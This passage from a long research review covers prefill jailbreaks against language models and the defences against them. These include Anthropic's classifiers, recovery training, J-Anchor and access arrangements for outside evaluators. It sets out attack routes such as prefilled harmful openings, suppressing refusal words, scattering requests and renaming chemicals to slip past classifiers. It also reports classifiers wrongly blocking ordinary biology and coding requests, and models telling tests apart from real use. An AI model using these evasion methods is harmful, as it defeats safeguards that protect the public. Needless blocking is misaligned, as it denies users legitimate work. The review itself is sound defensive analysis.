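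They suggest that DeepSeek's many partial successes show the model correcting itself through reasoning. But by their definition, a partial success contains more than one harmful sentence, so the model must have stopped during its answer. In one example, it begins a harmful tutorial and then abruptly calls the idea terrible. The ability to stop partway through an answer is useful, but it does not depend on a separate reasoning stage.

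Other results suggest that reasoning often changes little. The early leanings that Ri and colleagues measured usually persisted through reasoning, and reasoning did not protect GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 from requests split between a prompt and a schema.

A fairer test would send the same harmful requests to one model with reasoning on and off. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek's current models allow this. On DeepSeek, researchers could also compare planted reasoning, the model's own reasoning, and no reasoning, while keeping the opening of the answer the same. That would separate the harm done by planting bad reasoning from the protection lost when the model doesn't do its own.

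## Classifiers and training that work whatever the caller controls

A provider can keep a control and add a safeguard that works however the caller obtained the text. The main example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Hubinger cited in defence of prefill. Other researchers have tried to train the model itself to go back to refusing when its response opens with harmful text.

### From written rules to a classifier

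Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the classifier should block requests for help acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic varies these examples by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. It also includes ordinary requests so that the classifier learns to allow them. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

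The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the server stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. For an answer of *T* tokens $t_{1:T}$ with label *y* (1 if harmful, 0 if not), training minimized

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{next token}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

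The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. The second penalizes wrong estimates at every position, so the classifier learns to judge unfinished text. During training, Anthropic gradually replaced each estimate with the highest estimate up to that position. This matches how the server uses the classifier, because harmless words later in an answer cannot undo a decision to stop it.

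If a prefilled opening leads Claude to write instructions for making a nerve agent, the classifier checks those instructions just as it would after any other attack. A control can still make the classifier less effective if it helps the caller disguise the answer, for example with an unusual format. Anthropic's main results don't separate attacks that used prefill or a forced format from other attacks, so they don't show how large this effect is.

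### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that made the model answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

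The successful partial attacks mostly reworded questions to sound harmless or produced very long answers that happened to cover enough points. None used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the conversation with invented examples of the model complying. That is mildly reassuring about the long invented histories that worried Pola. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a server fault that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

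The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it too strict to use. Anthropic then built a cheaper system that covered only chemical weapons. In tests with automated attacks, this system cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak against this first-generation system.

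A smaller comparison separates the effect of the classifiers from that of safety training. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The testers had written these prompts to get past a safety-trained model, so the comparison understates how much training helps against plain harmful requests.

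### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or have the model replace chemical names with harmless words. A classifier that read only the request or only the answer could miss both. Such disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

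In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, that reads the answer together with the request. Reading both might also help against requests split between a prompt and a schema, if the classifier reads the schema too.

Reading the whole exchange raised the cost of the classifiers by half, so Anthropic added a cheap first stage. This is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it generates text. If $\psi_t$ stands for those numbers at token *t*, the probe's score is

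$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so one odd word does not trigger it. If the average is high, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

The table compares the designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

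| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Classifier cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. The system scored a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background and would have refused one in 2,000, presumably including some that should have been refused.

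The savings are clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found no universal jailbreak in either the third or the final design, but experts outside the bounty programme did find one in the third, with much effort and automated tools.

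### What the classifiers cover

All these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction. A classifier trained on a constitution about these weapons would not stop a caller who used prefill to get a fraudulent email or a harassing message.

Anthropic's current models have wider coverage. Its *Refusals and fallback* page lists classifier categories for biological harm, cyber harm, help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. A fifth category, "general harms", covers other areas of the usage policy, but the page does not specify which areas or how thoroughly the classifiers cover them. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams unless they involve malware or a similar cyber element, though Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the subjects that the cyber classifiers exclude. For anything the classifiers miss, protection still depends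 largely on Claude's own refusals.

### What the caller sees

When a classifier stops a request, the refusal label in the API's response usually comes with a category and a short explanation. According to Anthropic, Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so a program can tell them apart from the classifier's. If the classifier stops an answer partway, the developer should discard the partial text and remove or reword the request before continuing.

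Developers can also have the server send a blocked request to another Claude model. If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already written. This is similar to prefill, which Anthropic no longer lets callers use on these models, except that the caller does not choose the text.

Anthropic charges for classifier refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, even when they produce no text, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale. It says wrongful blocks are rare in these categories. In the cyber and general categories, it charges only if the answer had already begun.

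When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, users could not see its safeguards against helping to develop advanced AI models. Anthropic apologized and decided to make them visible, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Wrongful blocks on Claude Fable 5

The low refusal rate in the January study did not carry over to Anthropic's more capable models. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. At first, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

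Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In August, it rewrote the biology constitution to define harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

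Anthropic made its cyber classifiers stricter after researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

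Fable 5.1 has fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic. The burden on honest users therefore depends heavily on where a provider sets the threshold, and providers have a reason to set a stricter one for a more dangerous model.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed a remedy for their finding that safety training is concentrated in an answer's first tokens. They train the model on examples that start badly and then turn into a refusal. Each example combines a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. Training minimizes

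$$-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where π is the probability the model gives to the refusal. The length *k* varies, so the model practises recovering at different depths. At those points it initially gives a refusal very little probability, so each example changes it more than the predictable later words of an ordinary refusal would.

This training helped in later tests but did not solve the problem. On Llama-2, Rachidy and colleagues' attack still succeeded more than half the time after the training, and less often after their own defense, Strategic Deflection. The attack was a harder test than prefill alone because it also suppressed refusal words throughout the answer.

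Struppek and colleagues' results suggest that such training either had not been applied to most open-weight models by early 2026 or did not work well enough. Even a model that recovers may first write several harmful sentences, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did in some of Brůna and colleagues' tests. A classifier can also act late, but the server then stops the text, so the caller cannot prevent the stop by suppressing refusal words.

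### Whether models notice altered text

A model might resist prefill better if it recognized that someone else had written part of its answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this recognition in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences because a model that rejects a harmful prefill might only be reacting to the harm.

They wrote 1,527 either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options. This text appeared as reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of the answer, or as a complete earlier turn. They counted a model as resisting if it moved away from the option the text favoured. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether it had written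 all the earlier text.

The researchers report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often a model flags altered text and how often it accepts unaltered text. A model that always claims the text as its own scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55% to 68%, depending on the method of insertion, because it detected 9% to 35% of the texts that opposed its preference and never flagged an unaltered one. Four of the eight models in this test, including Claude Haiku 4.5, detected altered text at rates above chance.

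Detection and resistance had almost no relationship across the tests (correlation 0.08). When Wang and colleagues prefilled the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its own preference without flagging anything in another 12%. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected resistance.

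In more realistic conversations, how well a model identified its own text depended on the setting. Opus 4.5 did well on programming tasks but little better than chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of transcripts in which it had supposedly begun serious misconduct, but there were no genuine examples to show how often it would wrongly deny writing its own text. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 more often claimed work that had succeeded. The testing software had also left hidden tags in some messages, which Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially.

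In a more controlled test, 14 models judged whether one turn in an existing conversation had been replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers just asked for the next reply, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they rarely did.

The results give some support to Brůna and colleagues' suggestion that Claude Haiku 4.5 resists prefill because it notices text it didn't write. But noticing did not reliably lead to resistance, so a provider can't count on it as a safeguard. Noticing also complicates safety tests that use prefill, such as Anthropic's audit, since a model that recognizes the prefilled text may behave better than usual.

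### Restoring a refusal during generation

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) describe a defence that changes a model's internal state as it generates text and does not require retraining. They tested it on four small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

They used a technique called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words an intermediate state makes the model likely to produce. From lists of words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they derived one signal for refusal and another for harmfulness. Both weakened as a harmful prefill grew longer, but only the refusal signal fell to the level found in harmless conversations. The model therefore still represented the text as harmful when it no longer tended to refuse. This may also help a classifier like Anthropic's probe, which looks for signs of harm rather than refusal.

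J-Anchor measures both signals just before the prefill begins, in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. Simplified to a single refusal signal, its target $z^*$ and its correction $\delta_t$ at token *t* are

$$z^{*} = \rho \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harm}}), \qquad \delta_t = \sigma \max(0,\; z^{*} - z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the current refusal signal and σ converts the gap back to the model's own scale. Yang and colleagues set ρ to 2 or 3, so the defence pushes the signal well above its original level. A gate turns it on only if the request looked risky before the prefill.

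The table shows the range of attack success rates across three sets of harmful requests, as judged by a classifier.

| Model | Short prefill | Short prefill with J-Anchor | 500-token prefill | 500-token prefill with J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1–65.2% | 0–3.8% | 88.0–90.4% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5–89.0% | 0–0.6% | 90.6–94.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2–79.0% | 0–0.3% | 83.0–91.7% | 0–1.0% |
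| Qwen3-8B | 67.7–82.0% | 0–5.0% | 81.8–90.7% | 1.0–11.5% |

The harm to ordinary use was small. On two sets of harmless requests that sound risky, wrongful refusals rose by 0 to 5.3 percentage points. Scores on two sets of 100 mathematics problems changed by no more than three points. Without the gate, Qwen3.5-4B's score on the harder set fell from 87% to 43%.

How J-Anchor compares with rival defences depends on the judge. Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues developed alongside their prefill tests, repeatedly inserts the marker that opens the model's turn and checks whether the model would now refuse. One version uses a trained probe for this check. Under the main judge, that version wrongly refused 60.4% and 68.0% of the two harmless sets on Gemma, compared with 16.0% and 26.7% for J-Anchor. Under a second judge, its rates were 12.8% and 9.0%, slightly below J-Anchor's 15.6%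 and 11.7%. J-Anchor stopped more attacks on Gemma under both judges.

J-Anchor is weaker when the request is disguised. On Qwen3.5-4B, one automated method of rewriting requests succeeded 21% of the time against J-Anchor without any prefill, compared with 58% against the undefended model. Another attack approached its goal gradually over several turns and then added a 500-token prefill. In 16 of 100 such conversations the gate never turned on, and 13 of those 16 ended in a harmful answer. A caller who controls logit bias could also try to suppress the refusal words that J-Anchor makes more likely, but the experiments do not test this.

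### Removal, classifiers and training compared

| | Removing a control | Output classifiers | Recovery training | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Those that need the control | Any method, unless it disguises the text | Mainly harmful openings | Mainly prefill |
| Subjects covered | All | Those the provider chooses | Those the training carries over to | Requests the model recognizes as risky |
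| Main cost | Lost features and broken software | About 1% more computing in Anthropic's 2026 design | Further training | Extra calculation during generation |
| Wrongful refusals | None added | 0.05% of traffic at most in one test, many more on Fable 5 at launch | Depends on the training examples | 0 to 5.3 points more on two test sets |
| On another host | Lost unless that host removes it too | Lost unless that host runs them | Stays with the weights | Lost unless that host runs it |

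Removing a control protects even minor refusals, but only against attacks that need the control. Removing one would not have stopped Amazon's researchers, who used prompts alone on a model that already rejected prefill. Anthropic could respond to them in about two weeks by retraining a classifier, without changing the model or its API. A provider can therefore adapt a classifier to new attacks, but it needs separate rules for each subject the classifier covers and has to keep testing for wrongful blocks.

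How much prefill matters therefore depends on whether a classifier covers the request. When a caller asks for help with a biological weapon, a good classifier makes it much less important how the caller starts the model's response. On a subject without a classifier, the model's own refusal may be the only immediate barrier, so removing prefill or training the model to recover from it does more good.

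Anthropic's classifiers also seem to run when other companies' clouds serve Claude. Anthropic applies its billing rules for classifier refusals on every platform, and AWS documents how customers can retry a refused request on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic can arrange this because it decides how its partners serve the model. Hosts of open-weight models choose their own safeguards, so the same can't be assumed there. A host could build a similar probe because it has access to the model's internal state, which a gateway that only passes requests along lacks.

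Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the effects of its training but not the developer's classifier, and can try to undo that training. A developer who plans to release the weights therefore has the strongest reason to use recovery training, even though a classifier may protect the same model better on the developer's own service.

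## Access for researchers and outside evaluators

When a provider withdraws an output control, outside evaluators usually lose it too, because most of them use the same API as other customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let selected evaluators work inside the company, where they see far more than they could through an API. The terms published so far don't clearly include the withdrawn controls, and most other researchers still have only the API.

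### What outsiders lose

Researchers use log-probabilities to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They group the model's answers by the probability it gave them, then compare the average probability in each group *m* (conf) with the share of correct answers (acc). A common summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

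Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in the group and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 150 right, then gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The first group is off by 15 percentage points and the second by none, so the weighted average error is 10 points. Without logprobs, a researcher has to sample many answers to each question or ask the model how confident it is, and its stated confidence may not match its probabilities.

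Fixed sampling settings help researchers repeat an experiment. *The Instability of Safety* compared refusals at temperatures 0 and 1, and customers cannot run that comparison on Claude Opus 4.7 or later models. The loss is smaller for ordinary refusal tests. A single run at temperature 0 does not show how often a model would give a harmful answer at the settings people use. Many runs at the default settings are more informative, though they cost more.

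Prefill lets testers study how a model continues from a starting point they choose, and Anthropic still uses it in its own audits. Outside testers can no longer give Claude 4.6 or later models an unfinished answer to continue, so they have to rely on Anthropic for evidence of how these models would respond to prefill if someone stole the weights.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Customers usually can't tell whether a provider has altered the model behind an endpoint. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) showed that log-probabilities make such changes cheap to detect. The test requests a single token of output and compares the average log-probability of each candidate token over time. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as existing methods.

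The test uses averages because identical requests can return slightly different logprobs. If a token's logprob varies with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two averages of *n* requests each has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If a token's log-probability varies across identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a tester averages 100 requests on each of two dates, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.003. The tester can therefore detect a real shift of 0.01, which would raise a token's probability from 30% to only 30.3%. A tester who could see only text would need more than half a million requests on each date to detect that shift as clearly.

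A tester who detects a change cannot tell from the test what the provider did or whether it matters. New server software might shift the numbers slightly, while a retrained model could behave quite differently. The test also cannot show that the endpoint was serving the advertised model in the first place.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines that second problem, in which a host charges for one model and serves another. It rates log-probabilities as the strongest evidence available from software alone, but they are still not accurate enough to catch a determined host, and many APIs don't return them. The most robust remedy it describes is a trusted execution environment, hardware that can prove which code and weights produced an answer. Customers can use this check only if the host installs the hardware.

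Other methods don't need log-probabilities. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor runs the advertised model privately and calculates how probable each returned text was under that model. A host that substitutes a cheaper model only occasionally is hard to catch. If it does so for 5% of requests, an audit of 200 requests will contain only about ten substituted answers. The method needs the advertised model's weights, so customers cannot use it to check Claude or GPT-6. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that hosted models return, because many existing methods need access that hosts don't give.

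### Whether outputs are enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors miss too much if they can only send inputs and read outputs. With access to the weights and internal states (white-box access), auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The paper also argues that auditors should see training data, documentation, and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, it suggests contracts, secure sites, and systems that let auditors run their analyses without copying the weights.

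By this standard, output controls add only a little access. But removing them leaves auditors with less access than Casper and colleagues considered inadequate in early 2024, when outside testers could still set the temperature on the leading hosted models and prefill Claude's answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access gives evidence about the specific system, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and lets auditors repeat queries easily and run the same test on very different models. These are good reasons to keep public access useful. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more, and its reasons are compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough.

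Its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice is harder to accept, because some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, can often distinguish tests from real use.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, because a model can do damage inside the company developing it long before its release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. Restoring logprobs or prefill would not help with either problem.

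### Access in tiers

A provider could keep a control off its public endpoints and offer it to vetted researchers. This approach suits prefill fairly well, because few people need it for research. The provider could also leave its output classifiers on for them. Someone studying whether a model corrects its own mistakes could often work with the classifiers on, although a test of weapons-related answers might need an exemption.

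Tiered access works less well for log-probabilities. A dishonest host that knows which accounts belong to auditors can serve them the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. Audits that check for this substitution work best when auditors look like ordinary customers, so ordinary customers need access to log-probabilities too. For sampling settings, a special tier would make sense mainly for temperatures above the default, which Anthropic did not allow even before it withdrew the temperature setting.

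OpenAI already had a form of tiered access in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some outside testers received early versions of models, direct access to the reasoning text, or models without safety mitigations. The document doesn't mention log-probabilities or prefill. Testers studying what a model can do need prefill less if the model never refuses, but they can't use that model to test how robust the released version's refusals are.

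No public programme seems to let researchers apply for access to a single withdrawn control. Recent efforts have instead given a few organisations much broader access.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

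Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

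In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to the study, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the redacted evidence.

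METR's team may well be able to use prefill, since Anthropic uses it in its own audits. This is only an inference from the comparison with Anthropic's staff, because EconoTimes does not list any output controls.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

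| Assessor | What it examines | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw reasoning text and past transcripts |
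| Goodfire | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety | Model internals |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings. These terms look looser than those of 2025, when outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish.

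Transluce's published terms don't mention log-probabilities, sampling settings or prefill. The description of METR's access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which could mean generating text from them or just selecting some of them to study. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access during the pilot. It plans to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, so if it asks for an output control, outsiders should eventually learn whether OpenAI agreed.

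### Objections to selected access

The companies choose who examines them, an objection Gyges made in September, before METR's team had started at Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

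These problems are serious for judgments that nobody else can check, such as how to interpret redacted evidence, but less so for measurements that outsiders can repeat. If METR reported that a model resists prefill, a rival group with access to the same control could test the result. Public or widely shared controls therefore make it easier to trust selected evaluators.

Critics also say that OpenAI gave less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such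 assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but considers the partners credible and their investigations valuable.

A small group with no connections to a provider has little chance of getting such access. This would be a loss, because much of the useful work on output controls needed only ordinary API access. Brůna and colleagues used it to find that one of Google's endpoints still accepted prefill after another had stopped. Evaluators working inside a company on its largest training run are unlikely to look for that kind of gap, and they can't see what another company's cloud does with the model.

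Attackers could also steal the API keys that give researchers special access. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only with public models, and METR believes the attackers did not access sensitive information. A key that also allowed prefill or turned off a classifier would have been more useful to them. Providers can reduce this risk by keeping logs and limiting each key to particular models and computers. OpenAI's assessors work on site, which is safer still but excludes researchers who cannot spend weeks in its offices.

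### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who cannot get a control on a hosted model can study an open-weight model instead. They can read every logit, fix the sampling settings, write any opening for the model's response and keep the same version for years. They also have the white-box access that Casper and colleagues want. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require a model's weights.

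Researchers should run open-weight models themselves to benefit fully from them. *API-TAIL* notes that hosts choose their own temperature, cutoffs, repetition penalties, default system prompts and server software, usually without documenting them. Two hosts can therefore get different results from the same weights even if both are acting honestly. A study that uses an open-weight model through one host may partly measure the effects of that host's choices.

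Even a careful result from an open-weight model may not apply to a closed one, because developers train their models differently. In Brůna and colleagues' experiment, tailored openings worked on most requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash but almost never on Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. A hosted service may also run classifiers that a private copy lacks, and the software that lets a model use tools can change its capabilities.

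Open-weight models are better suited to finding out why a control weakens refusals than to estimating how much it weakens them in a particular product. Qi and colleagues could compare a chat model with its base version token by token only because they had both sets of weights. Estimating the effect in a product requires testing the model as customers receive it. If the control is no longer public, only the provider and those it grants access can run that test.
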